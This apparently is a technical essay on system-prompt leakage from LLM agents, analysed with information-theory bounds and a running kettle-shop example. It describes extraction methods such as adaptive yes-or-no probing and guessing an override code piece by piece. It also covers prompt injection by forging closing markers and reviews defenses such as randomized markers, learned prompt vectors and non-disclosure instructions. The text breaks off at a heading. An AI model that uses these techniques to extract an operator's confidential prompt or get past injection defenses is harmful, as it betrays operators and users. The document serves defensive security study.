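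Finding the best possible attack is also difficult. Köpf and Basin's method lists every possible secret, and the computation grows so quickly with the number of queries that they used an approximation, picking the most informative query at each step. They tested it on circuits that handle numbers of two to eight bits. There are too many possible system prompts to list.

### How much can leak in total

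More queries don't always reveal more. One of Köpf and Basin's circuits multiplies integers by doubling a number for every bit of the key and doing an extra addition for every 1. Its running time depends only on how many 1s the key contains. For an 8-bit key, there are nine possible counts, and knowing the count reveals 2.54 bits on average. The other 5.46 bits never leak through the running time, however often the attacker measures it. In a circuit for exponentiation, however, a second measurement could reveal everything the first had left unknown.

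The total leakage is therefore limited by which secrets an outsider can ever tell apart. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) formalizes this by grouping secrets that produce the same reactions under every strategy, and proves that adaptive and fixed strategies have the same maximum leakage if the attacker can ask enough questions. Adaptive probing finds the shop's refund limit in four claims and fixed probing takes 15, but both leak 4 bits. *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, by Backes and Köpf, proves a related limit for repeated observations that vary at random.

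Two versions of an agent's configuration can produce the same ordinary answers, for example when their refund rules differ only in cases that never come up. The agent might still reveal which version it has by stating its rule. This makes it hard to establish a limit on the total number of bits a language model can leak, because an operator would have to rule out every query that could make the agent reveal the difference.

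### Why average leakage can be misleading

Two systems can leak almost the same number of bits on average but pose very different risks. Geoffrey Smith made this point in 2009 with two simple programs. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) says Smith's argument went against the prevailing use of Shannon's information theory to measure leaks.

Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. A second program always prints the last nine bits. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) gives formulas for the average leakage of these programs, which work out to 8.17 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second. By this measure, the first program is slightly safer, even though it prints the whole secret one time in eight.

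The program that reveals the whole number one time in eight is much more dangerous to someone whose secret must withstand a single guess. The other program reveals the last nine bits, which leaves an observer about one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the rest.

Smith proposed measuring uncertainty by the probability V that the best single guess is right. The min-entropy is −log₂ V, and the leakage is the amount by which it falls:

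leakage = log₂(V after / V before)

This gives 61 bits for the program that sometimes prints everything and 9 bits for the other.

The same problem can arise with an agent. Suppose the kettle shop's agent reveals its full override code in one conversation out of 100 and otherwise reveals nothing about it. Its average leakage is 0.36 bits per conversation. Another version always reveals whether the code starts with a digit, which leaks 0.64 bits. The first version is far worse despite its lower average, because an outsider who starts 100 independent conversations with it has a 63% chance of getting the complete code, while 100 conversations with the second version reveal only 0.64 bits in total.

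Counting a system's possible reactions helps avoid this mistake. If a system has r possible reactions, one query can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most r. Ten yes-or-no answers can raise the chance of guessing the override code from one in 56.8 billion to at most one in 55 million, even with the best choice of questions.

This kind of limit can also cover parts or properties of a secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) studies maximal leakage, which measures the largest factor by which an observation can improve the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. An operator can use it without knowing whether an outsider wants the whole prompt or only the factory's name. The paper proves that this factor is the same whether the outsider has one guess or several, since more guesses raise the chance of success both with and without the observation.

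### A prompt of 4,000 tokens

A system prompt of 4,000 tokens is about as long as the shortest in Li and colleagues' group of prompts from real services. If each token carries 3 bits, because the earlier text makes it partly predictable, the prompt holds 12,000 bits. At 2 bits per token, the minimums below for yes-or-no answers would be a third lower, but copying the prompt would still take eight replies.

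| What each query returns | Bits per query | Minimum queries for the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no that is always right | 1 | 12,000 |
| A yes or no that is wrong 30% of the time | 0.119 | About 101,000 |
| 500 tokens copied from a new part of the prompt | 1,500 | 8 |

Majority voting would take about 2.1 million queries, far more than the minimum of 101,000 in the table. By the earlier formula, an attacker would have to ask each of the 12,000 questions 175 times to keep the chance of any wrong answer to about 1%. An attack closer to the minimum would have to combine evidence from different questions more efficiently.

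Recovering the prompt's rules takes far fewer bits than recovering its wording. If 20 rules matter and each has four equally plausible versions, they hold only 40 bits. Learning them takes at least 40 yes-or-no answers if every answer is correct, or 337 if 30% are wrong. This assumes the outsider already knows the possible versions of each rule, and finding those is often the hardest part.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes two attacks on a simulated office assistant. In one, the attacker recovered a random n-bit key with about n yes-or-no questions, succeeding more than 99% of the time. That number of questions is close to the theoretical minimum, and it is enough only if the answers are almost always right. In the other, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. At one bit per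 character, the report holds about 3,000 bits, so the attacker gained very roughly 135 bits per turn. These results illustrate the arithmetic, but a simulation is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

### Measuring leakage on seven models

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to relate measured leakage to the number of queries an attack needs. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models, all now old. The attacker could see the answer alone or with token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both.

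The experiments covered three kinds of attack: extracting system prompts, getting a model to produce harmful answers (jailbreaking), and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. For system prompts, the researchers used 1,000 test examples from a public collection and averaged the results of five runs. They counted an extraction as successful if its ROUGE-L score, which measures text overlap, was at least 0.80 out of 1. They stopped after 2,000 queries.

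According to the abstract, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the full reasoning. These figures cover the three kinds of attack together, and the conclusion reports the drop from thousands of queries to tens specifically for jailbreaks. The paper gives no separate counts for system prompts, so it doesn't support the claim that extracting one takes a thousand queries.

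The relationship between leakage and queries is easier to apply to system prompts. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the two on logarithmic scales and fitted a line for each model and kind of attack. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries needed. For adaptive attacks, the models' average slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. Only one of the seven models showed a statistically significant departure from −1, for at least one of the three kinds of attack. With 21 lines to test, about one such result would be likely by chance.

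Attacks that only reworded a fixed set of requests had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. They took far more queries, and extra information hardly helped because the attacks did not use it. Showing users token probabilities or reasoning therefore most helps an outsider who adapts their questions to earlier replies.

However, Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many bits a reply reveals about a label that records whether the attack succeeded, not about the system prompt itself. A yes-or-no label holds at most 1 bit, even if the reply contains a complete 12,000-bit prompt. The measured leakage therefore can't replace C in the formula for identifying a prompt.

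The choice of label may also explain part of the slope. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the first success takes 1/s attempts on average. When success is rare, the label's entropy is low but rises with s. Raising s from one in 1,000 to one in 100 cuts the average number of attempts tenfold and raises the entropy about sevenfold, from 0.011 to 0.081 bits. Some inverse relationship between entropy and attempts would therefore appear even if the attacker learned nothing from failed attempts.

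Another result suggests that measured leakage alone doesn't determine how many queries an attack needs. Making the models' choice of words less random increased the number of queries needed at the same measured leakage. The points on the plot moved up, but their slope didn't change.

### Checking the proposed limit

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem stating that every attack with an error rate of at most e needs

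n ≥ log₂(1/e) / I

queries, where I is the most information about the target that one query can leak. A simple case shows that this can't be right. Suppose the secret is a single bit and the system reveals it reliably. I is 1, and one query settles the matter with no chance of error. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of seven queries. For one in a million it gives 20, and the number keeps growing as e shrinks.

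The last step of the proof is wrong. Let T be the target. By Fano's inequality, at least H(T) − nI bits of uncertainty remain after n queries, and the proof shows that at most log₂(1/e) bits remain, so nI is at least H(T) − log₂(1/e). The paper instead concludes that nI is at least log₂(1/e), which does not follow.

For a secret with many possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin also give the limit derived above from Fano's inequality, with I in place of C. That version is correct if I is the most any query can leak about the secret itself. They then replace it with log₂(1/e) / I, which is valid for a large enough secret but much weaker. For a 12,000-bit prompt, 1 bit per query and an error rate of 1%, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 11,879 queries, while the simplified formula gives seven.

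#### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The term log₂(1/e) does belong in the related problem of deciding between two possibilities from noisy replies. Sequential testing is an efficient method for this. After each reply, the observer takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that reply is under one possibility than under the other, and adds it to a running score. The observer stops when the score is far enough from zero in either direction. Canvel and colleagues used this approach to recover an email password from noisy response times.

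Suppose each answer is wrong 30% of the time and the observer accepts a 1% chance of error. Each answer moves the score by log₂(0.7/0.3), or 1.22 bits, and the observer stops when the score passes 6.63 bits. This happens once one answer is six ahead of the other, which takes about 15 queries on average. A majority vote with a fixed number of repetitions needs 31 by exact calculation, compared with the earlier formula's upper bound of 58. Both methods need fewer queries than the supposed minimum of log₂(1/e) / I, which is 56 here.

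The speed of a sequential test depends on a quantity called divergence. If P₁ and P₀ give the probability of each reply under the two possibilities, the divergence of P₁ from P₀ is

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(z) log₂[P₁(z) / P₀(z)]

where the sum covers every possible reply z. It is the average evidence that one reply adds to the score when P₁ is true. Kaneko and Baldwin state that, for two equally likely possibilities, the mutual information equals the mean of D(P₁‖P₀) and D(P₀‖P₁). In the example with 30% errors, that mean is 0.489 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.119. For answers that are always right, the divergences are infinite and the mutual information is 1 bit.

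The correct expression compares each distribution with their average, M:

I = ½ D(P₁‖M) + ½ D(P₀‖M)

Despite this error, the claim about what a sequential tester can achieve still holds. Both D(P₁‖P₀) and D(P₀‖P₁) are at least twice the mutual information, so the tester needs no more than about log₂(1/e) / I queries on average, plus a small constant. The formula therefore gives a number of answers that is enough to decide between two possibilities, not the minimum an attacker needs. An operator who relied on the supposed minimum of 56 and allowed each customer 50 noisy answers would wrongly expect an attacker to fail, because 31 answers are enough.

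The observed link between disclosure and query counts also still holds, because it comes from the experiments rather than the proof. It is evidence only about the attacks and models tested, and an untried attack could be faster.

### Why free text has no useful worst-case limit

The counting argument works well for a program that can only pay a claim or pass it to staff. If the shop allows a customer 20 claims, the decisions can distinguish at most 2²⁰ configurations, or about a million. But this bound holds only if the operator counts everything the customer can observe. If the customer can also distinguish ten response times, there are 20 possible combinations of decision and response time, and each claim could reveal up to 4.3 bits.

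With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰ possible free-text replies of 500 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 8,300, so each reply can leak at most about 8,300 bits, and a 12,000-bit prompt could leak in two replies. This limit is the same for an agent that copies its prompt on request and one that never reveals a word of it, so an operator can't use it to tell which one is safe.

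An operator can't get a more useful limit by measuring average leakage over test queries, because Fano's inequality requires the most that any query can leak. Suppose 10,000 test queries leak an average of 0.001 bits each. At that rate, recovering the prompt would take about 12 million queries, but a single untested query that makes the agent copy 500 tokens of its prompt would reveal 1,500 bits. Smith's programs show that the average would be an unreliable guide to the risk even if the operator had tested every query.

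The measurements can also be too low. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated mutual information with three methods designed to give lower bounds and used the highest result. This is a reasonable way to show that a reply leaks at least a certain amount, but an operator who wants a guarantee needs an upper bound, which these methods don't provide.

### A thousand queries or one

Kaneko and Baldwin's thousand queries can't be compared directly with the results of JustAsk, which recorded a success on the first attempt for 85% of its 41 models. JustAsk mostly judged success by whether extracted texts agreed in meaning, while Kaneko and Baldwin required a large overlap with the true wording. Their summary figure also includes jailbreaks and forgotten text, and the two studies used different models and attack methods.

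An average number of queries can also hide immediate leaks, so a high average doesn't mean that every prompt is protected. With a cap of 2,000 queries, the average would be about 1,000 if every prompt took about 1,000 attempts, but also if half of the prompts leaked on the first attempt and the other half never leaked.

Even when a first success takes many attempts, the information may arrive all at once. Suppose an agent refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests and answers the remaining one with its entire 12,000-bit prompt. If the refusals reveal nothing, the agent leaks an average of 12 bits per query, 12 times the capacity of a perfect yes-or-no oracle. An outsider who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of getting the whole prompt, and otherwise gets nothing.

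A padding attack progresses more predictably. An attacker who has made half the queries needed has recovered about half the block, and an operator who stops the attack then protects the rest. With an agent that occasionally copies its instructions, a limit on queries lowers the chance of a leak but not its size.

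## Whether fresh randomness in each session survives adaptive probing

Adaptive probing works because each reply helps the outsider choose the next question. An operator might try to prevent this by changing something at random in every session, so that answers from earlier sessions no longer apply. For each conversation, the kettle shop could put new text markers around the customer's messages, reword its system prompt, or give its staff a new override code.

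New markers or wording in each session would not hide the refund limit. The limit stays the same, so four well-chosen claims still find it, even in separate sessions. Canvel and colleagues recovered an email password this way, although every session had new encryption keys. A new override code in every session makes evidence about old codes useless, but the outsider can work on the current code until the session ends. If the code changes after every guess, the outsider can't build on earlier answers.

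### Guessing a secret whole

Suppose a secret has K equally likely values and the outsider can only guess it whole. If the secret never changes, the outsider can rule out each wrong value, and the average number of guesses is (K + 1)/2. If it changes after every guess, a wrong guess rules out nothing, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/K and the average is K. Changing the secret as often as possible only roughly doubles the average number of guesses, which is about the same as making the secret one bit longer.

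In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) calculated how much fresh randomness would strengthen a defense that puts parts of a program at random positions in memory. To exploit a certain kind of bug, an attacker needs to know where a piece of code is, and the defense forces the attacker to guess. The 32-bit Linux system they attacked had 65,536 possible positions. Each wrong guess crashed one of the web server's processes, and the server replaced it with another that used the same positions. The attack took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials. Choosing new positions after every crash would have doubled the expected number of guesses, from 32,768 to 65,536.

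Shacham and colleagues concluded that increasing the number of possible positions is much better than changing the positions more often. Going from 16 random bits to the 40 they expected on 64-bit computers multiplies the number of possible positions by almost 17 million. But they noted that frequent changes limit the damage if the positions leak in some other way.

### Testing a secret in pieces

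Frequent changes help far more when the system's reaction shows whether part of a guess is right. Suppose the secret has L pieces with A possible values each. If the secret stays the same, the outsider can work out one piece at a time, which takes at most A × L guesses. If it changes after every guess, a piece guessed correctly is out of date by the next guess, so the outsider has to get every piece right at once, which takes Aᴸ guesses on average.

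*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that when a server restarts after a crash, guessing a secret in pieces can take far fewer attempts than guessing it whole. Many programs keep a random value called a canary in memory and stop if an overflowing input has changed it. An attacker who can overwrite a single byte of the canary can tell whether the guess was right by whether the program crashes. Guessing an 8-byte canary this way takes about 1,024 attempts on average, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁸ for guessing it whole. Guessing a program's random position in memory on 64-bit Linux took an average of 640 requests in pieces, compared with about 134 million whole.

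This works only if the restarted process keeps its old random values. The web server nginx kept them because it copied an existing process to create each new one. The researchers' tool took control of vulnerable servers in under 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes. The database MySQL restarted from scratch after a crash and drew new values. The attack on it still succeeded, but only because the bug let the attackers avoid the canary and the main program stayed at a fixed memory address by default.

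Bittau and colleagues recommend drawing new values after every crash, independently for each process, so that learning one process's values doesn't help an attacker against another. They also suggest using a new canary for each user or request.

The same arithmetic applies to the kettle shop's override code if a program reports the position of the first wrong character. The table compares that program with one that only accepts or rejects the whole code.

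| When the code changes | Average guesses, whole code | Average guesses, one character at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4 billion | About 190 |
| After every 62 guesses | 56.8 billion | About 57,000 |
| After every guess | 56.8 billion | 56.8 billion |

With 62 guesses per session, the outsider has about one chance in 920 of completing the code before it changes, so success takes about 920 sessions on average, or only about 57,000 guesses. A new secret in each session therefore gives strong protection only if the session allows very few guesses. TLS servers that ended the session at the first error allowed just one. The outsider also gains less, because a code found this way stops working when the session ends.

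Rakotonirina and Köpf, in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, describe when an outsider can split a constant secret like this. The program must consist of parts that depend on the secret, and the outsider must be able to vary one part's running time while holding the others' constant. The work required for the attack then grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of exponentially. If the parts' running times vary independently on random inputs, the outsider doesn't need to choose inputs carefully, and can recover n parts with probability 1 − ε from a number of random inputs that grows only as fast as n ln(n/ε).

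A system prompt may well have a similar structure, since a customer can ask about refunds without involving the rule about the factory. Twenty rules with four plausible versions each have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but an outsider who can test the rules separately needs to try at most 80 versions. The shop can't solve this by drawing new rules at random for each session, because its refund limit is useful only if it is the same for every customer.

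### Random reactions around a constant secret

The shop could instead keep its refund limit but, for each claim, secretly lower it by $25, leave it alone or raise it by $25, with equal probability. Suppose an outsider has narrowed the limit down to $200 or $225. The shop now pays a $225 claim two times in three if the true limit is $225 and one time in three if it is $200. A single claim no longer reveals the limit, but by the majority-vote formula, 83 claims are enough to identify it with 99% reliability. The random adjustment therefore doesn't prevent the attack, though that many false claims might well attract attention.

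Backes and Köpf found the same pattern in blinding, Brumley and Boneh's preferred defense, because the private key stays the same while the random numbers change. Backes and Köpf calculated how much the running time of one exponentiation circuit would reveal about short keys to an attacker who didn't know the blinded inputs, then extrapolated to longer keys. The first measurement revealed almost half of the information about the key. Later measurements added much less, but an unlimited number would reveal the whole key.

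They also proved that unlimited observations of this kind reveal only how often each reaction occurs. Fresh randomness can therefore hide a constant secret permanently only if the secret doesn't affect those frequencies. The kettle shop could achieve this by paying every claim with the same probability, but then it would no longer have a refund limit.

### A limit that grows slowly

A constant secret behind fresh randomness may still leak too slowly to matter. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, gave a limit for the case in which each observation has one of m possible outcomes. After n observations, the leakage in bits is at most

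m log₂(n + 1)

If the observations are drawn independently from the same distribution, their order contains no information about the key, so the attacker learns only how many times each outcome occurred. Each of the m counts is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ combinations, and the logarithm of that number gives the formula for the limit.

Suppose a server releases its replies at only five possible times and their order does not matter. A million observations then leak at most 5 × log₂ 1,000,001, or about 100 bits. The counts for the five times must add up to a million, which lowers the limit to about 75 bits. If the order mattered, the counting argument would allow 2.3 million bits.

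Bucketing restricts replies to a few set times. According to *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010), any public-key encryption that meets a standard definition of security still meets it under timing attacks if the server uses both blinding and bucketing. Köpf and Smith also proved tighter limits on how much the observations can improve an attacker's best single guess at the key.

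How much protection such a limit offers depends on the size of the secret. A leak of 100 bits would leave most of a key with thousands of random bits unknown. But after about 140 observations, the formula with five outcomes no longer guarantees any protection for the shop's 35.7-bit override code.

The limit also holds only if the attacker neither chooses nor knows the input that the secret acts on. In an example from Backes and Köpf, a system holds an 8-bit key, and each reaction reveals one bit of it, which the system picks at random without disclosing its position. An observer can then learn only the number of 1s in the key, as with Köpf and Basin's multiplication circuit, no matter how many reactions they see.

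In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos use almost the same example but let the outsider choose the bit. Eight queries then reveal the entire key. Köpf and Dürmuth's formula would allow at most 6.3 bits for two outcomes and eight observations, so the limit doesn't hold for chosen inputs. Bucketing alone is therefore insufficient, even with only two possible reply times.

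Bucketing can still help by forcing an outsider to guess more of a secret at once. Terauchi and Antonopoulos analyze a program that checks an n-bit password from left to right and has k possible delays. An outsider has to guess about n/k bits at once to see any difference in the delay. For a 128-bit password, that means 8 bits with 16 possible delays and 64 bits with two. They also show that bucketing provides security in general if the program's ordinary output is secure by itself and the delay doesn't depend on anything the outsider chooses, though it may depend on the secret.

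### Why an agent's random wording is different

Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so an agent may answer the same question differently in two sessions. Köpf and Dürmuth's limit applies to this randomness in one narrow case, where an outsider sends an identical question in every fresh session, records only whether the agent refuses, and the sessions don't affect one another. A million replies then reveal at most log₂ 1,000,001, or about 19.9 bits, because the only information is the number of refusals.

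But an outsider can also change the question. Each new question has its own refusal rate, so the limits add up. For 36 different questions asked 100 times each, the combined limit is 36 × log₂ 101, or about 240 bits. An outsider might not be able to learn that much, but the limit no longer rules out recovering even the 35.7-bit override code. If the outsider also records the text of the replies, there are far too many possible outcomes for the limit to be useful.

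Blinding works because the server can remove the effect of the random number after the calculation. An agent can't disguise a customer's question this way, because its reply has to answer what the customer asked. Random wording only adds noise to a reaction that the outsider still controls, and the outsider can average out that noise by repeating the question.

### Random markers against prompt injection

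Researchers have tested fresh randomness in agents, but to stop attackers from impersonating the operator rather than to hide configuration. An agent's program often puts markers around the user's message and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. If the markers never change, an attacker who knows them can put the closing marker inside a message, so that the text after it looks as if it came from the operator.

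*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For each request, PPA randomly picks a pair of markers from a prepared list. It can also randomly pick one of several wordings for the instruction that explains the markers to the model.

Let n be the number of pairs on the list. An attack can succeed even when the attacker has guessed the wrong pair, and p is the average probability of this. For an attacker who knows the list and guesses one pair, the probability of success is

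P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

With 100 pairs and p at 5%, P is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and p at 1%, it is about 1.1%. For an attacker who doesn't know the list, Wang and colleagues drop the 1/n term, which gives 4.95% in the first example. This is slightly too low. An attacker who never guesses the right pair always has the wrong one, so the probability should be p, or 5%.

A longer list reduces only the 1/n term, so even an infinite list would leave the attacker a 5% chance per attempt. The attacker can also retry, and at 5.95% per attempt, at least one of 12 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed.

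Wang and colleagues therefore tried to reduce p as well. They tested 100 pairs of markers against strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model produce variations, ending up with 84 pairs. Long markers with explicit labels for the beginning and end worked best. They then tried 1,200 prepared attacks, five times each, on an agent that summarized text. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.9% with GPT-4, 4.3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% with Llama 3.3. Llama was much more vulnerable to attacks that asked it to play a role, which succeeded 33% of the time.

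These figures don't show how much of the protection came from randomness, because the main test had no comparison with one good pair of markers used every time. The wording of the instructions clearly mattered. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues tried five wordings with the same list of markers, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 21% to 95%.

The attacks also came from a fixed collection. PPA is meant to stop attackers from learning from failed attempts, but Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. In Kaneko and Baldwin's 2025 experiments, adaptive attacks needed far fewer queries than attacks that only reworded fixed requests, which is a reason for caution.

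### New markers for every request

Another weakness of a list of 84 pairs is that pairs repeat. If a pair appears in one of the agent's replies, the attacker can use it when PPA picks that pair again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, found that one pair came up eight times in 100 requests. The list is also public in the project's code.

In May 2026, Dorzhiev and Liu published a version that creates a new pair of markers for every request. It hashes the time, a session identifier and a fresh random number into a string that looks random, and each marker contains 96 bits of this string. The chance of guessing a pair is negligible, and a leaked pair is useless in any other request. Someone with access to the server's logs might still be able to reconstruct the markers, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key to the calculation.

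They compared the two versions on Llama 3.3, with 100 runs for each of the first two rows in the table and 30 for each of the others.

| What happened | Markers from a list | New markers for every request |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed a disguised, urgent instruction | 88% | 38% |
| Model obeyed an instruction meant to override its task | 9% | 0% |
| Model obeyed an instruction split into parts | 87% | 13% |
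| Markers appeared in the reply after input with fake markers | 47% | 0% |
| Markers appeared in the reply after a direct request for them | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 88% to 38% is too large to be chance, but ending marker reuse can't explain it. No markers leaked in any of those runs, and the attack used the same prepared text every time, so it could not have exploited an earlier leak. The new markers all have the long, labeled form that Wang and colleagues found most effective, which may account for much of the improvement. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same attack succeeded 45% of the time with the list and 38% with new markers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

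Dorzhiev and Liu also understate the margin of error for their tests with 30 runs. They give 9 percentage points for a rate near 50%, but their own formula gives about 17. The largest differences are still convincing, but they describe a smaller drop, from 40% to 20% for an attack that combined several techniques, as only suggestive, and it is not convincing at this sample size.

The paper gives the extra time per request as 2.7 microseconds, but the averages it reports (1.4 and 4.1 milliseconds) differ by 2.7 milliseconds. Either delay is tiny compared with the half second or more that a model usually takes to reply. Neither figure includes the delay from losing the prefix cache for everything after a new marker, which could be much larger if the prompt is long.

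### What changing markers leave exposed

Both versions of PPA are designed to stop the model from following injected instructions, not to keep the system prompt confidential. The model still receives the complete prompt with every request. If an outsider gets the model to copy that prompt once, the markers will have expired by the next session, but the refund limit and the factory's name will be as useful as before.

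The markers are part of the hidden text, and in Dorzhiev and Liu's test the model disclosed them in all 30 runs with direct requests, whether or not they were new. Dorzhiev and Liu recommend a separate filter to catch markers in replies, but it would not recognize a refund rule.

PPA may make it harder to extract prompts through injected instructions, but neither paper measured this. It has no obvious effect on an outsider who submits ordinary claims, compares ordinary answers or measures how long a photograph takes to check, because none of these methods requires the model to disobey its instructions.

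However, fresh markers could protect even a constant prompt against one kind of test, in which an outsider uses a shared prefix cache to confirm a guess about the prompt. An unpredictable marker at the beginning of the prompt would prevent this even if the outsider had guessed everything after the marker. A marker placed later protects only the text that follows it.

Rewording the whole system prompt would change more than replacing the markers would, but the rules would still have to mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues successfully recognized reworded copies, which suggests that rewording preserves much of the behavior a prompt produces, although they were not testing a defense.

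Neither PPA paper tests a fully reworded system prompt against an outsider who adapts each question to earlier replies. Such a test would need to count the rules the outsider recovers, because a low score for matching words could simply reflect the rewording. Rewording the prompt for each session would also make it harder to check an extraction by looking for identical text across sessions. It would hinder Yang and colleagues' method less, because that method, which they used on 1,200 applications, accepted replies that agreed in meaning.

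## What reduces leakage, and what it costs

Fresh randomness doesn't hide the kettle shop's rules because the agent still has to follow them, and most other defenses have the same problem. Jiang, Jin and He noted in *PromptKeeper* (2024) that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is to leave it out of the model's input, but then it has no effect. An operator who wants the prompt to work therefore has to accept some leakage, and reducing it usually means giving up some usefulness, speed or openness.

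### Seven defenses in one test

Yang and colleagues, who found leaks in 89% of 1,200 applications, also compared seven published defenses. Their benchmark, LeakBench, has 50 system prompts based on real ones, 200 attacks for each of three models, and about 5,000 ordinary questions to check that the applications still work. The attacks came from online collections, handwritten examples in earlier research, and a program that searches for effective wording.

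Four of the defenses add text to the system prompt: random rare words, a long meaningless opening, a fake prompt, or an instruction called Only Local Lookup. PromptKeeper checks each reply. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that influence the model as a prompt would but don't correspond to words.

A language model scored the results from 1 to 10. The ranges cover the three models, except that PromptObfuscation worked with only two.

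| Defense | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers | Match with undefended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rare words | 5.4–6.0 | 6.0–7.2 | 6.8–7.0 |
| Meaningless opening | 5.6–5.7 | 6.3–7.4 | 7.0–7.3 |
| Fake prompt | 5.3–6.2 | 6.3–7.2 | 6.6–6.8 |
| Only Local Lookup | 6.1–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 6.7–7.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 | 4.7–5.8 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 | 4.5–5.2 |
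| SysVec | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 | 5.0–5.6 |

The added text did little harm to ordinary answers, but the prompts still leaked. It may have barely reduced leakage, since undefended applications scored between 6.1 and 7.5 in a separate test with other attacks. The learned vectors nearly stopped the leaks but made the applications noticeably worse. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison between defenses is more useful than the scores.

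### Instructions not to disclose the prompt

Zheng and colleagues tested written instructions on much stronger models. They gave each model a known prompt and used JustAsk, their extraction agent, to try to extract it. The prompt had either no protection, a plain ban on disclosure, or "attack-aware" instructions that described JustAsk's strategies and how to respond to them. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt, with 1 as a perfect match.

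| Model | No protection | Plain ban | Attack-aware instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain ban reduced average similarity by 6.0%, and the attack-aware instructions reduced it by 18.4%. But those instructions covered the same strategies JustAsk used, so the test doesn't show how well they would work against unfamiliar ones.

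These percentages also don't measure how much information the instructions protected, because unrelated text doesn't score zero. When Jiang and colleagues attacked models that had no system prompt, the replies still averaged about 73 out of 100 for similarity to the prompts the researchers wanted to protect, though on a different scale from the one Zheng and colleagues used. If text that revealed nothing scored 0.5 in Zheng and colleagues' test, the attack-aware instructions would have removed about 60% of the similarity above that level, and the plain ban about 20%. If it scored 0.3, the figures would be about 32% and 10%.

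*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes instructions as an effective defense. However, it tested only handwritten attacks, and Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of instruction-based defenses in LeakBench to newer attacks, including program-optimized ones. An operator can also optimize the defense. *PSM* (2025) does this with a language model and aims to reduce leakage without losing too much usefulness. It doesn't need access to the protected model's weights.

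### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues trace the failure of these instructions to how a model weighs the different parts of its input. To produce the next token, the model gives each earlier token i a score ℓᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The weights, known as attention, add up to 1 and help determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Let A_def be the average attention on the tokens of the instruction against disclosure, and A_adv the average on the tokens of the attacker's message. The instruction's share is

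A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 instructions, for 200,000 tests per model. The instruction's share of the model's attention tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even for the first token of the reply. They call this shift toward the attacker's message "attention drift".

Yang and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the gap appears. The model's internal representations of the two texts showed almost no difference in size. A clear gap first appeared in the scores. They attribute this to the model composing a reply to the attacker's message, which makes that message more relevant to what it will write next. The exponential function then widens the gap, giving a token with a score of 2 about 7.4 times the weight of a token with a score of 0.

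The average scores they report can explain only part of this. In Llama 2, about 1.5% of the attacker's tokens and 1.4% of the instruction's tokens scored zero or more, and these averaged 0.335 and 0.242. If only these tokens mattered and each had its group's average score, the attacker's message would get about 21% more attention per token. The same calculation gives 19% for Llama 3.1 and 64% for Mistral. Yang and colleagues describe the final gap as pronounced, so a few tokens with very high scores may account for much of it.

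The low attention may also be partly a result of the leak. Instructions against disclosure often include a sentence to use as a refusal, and a model that writes this sentence will attend to the instruction containing it, whereas a model that copies out the prompt is less likely to.

### AREA

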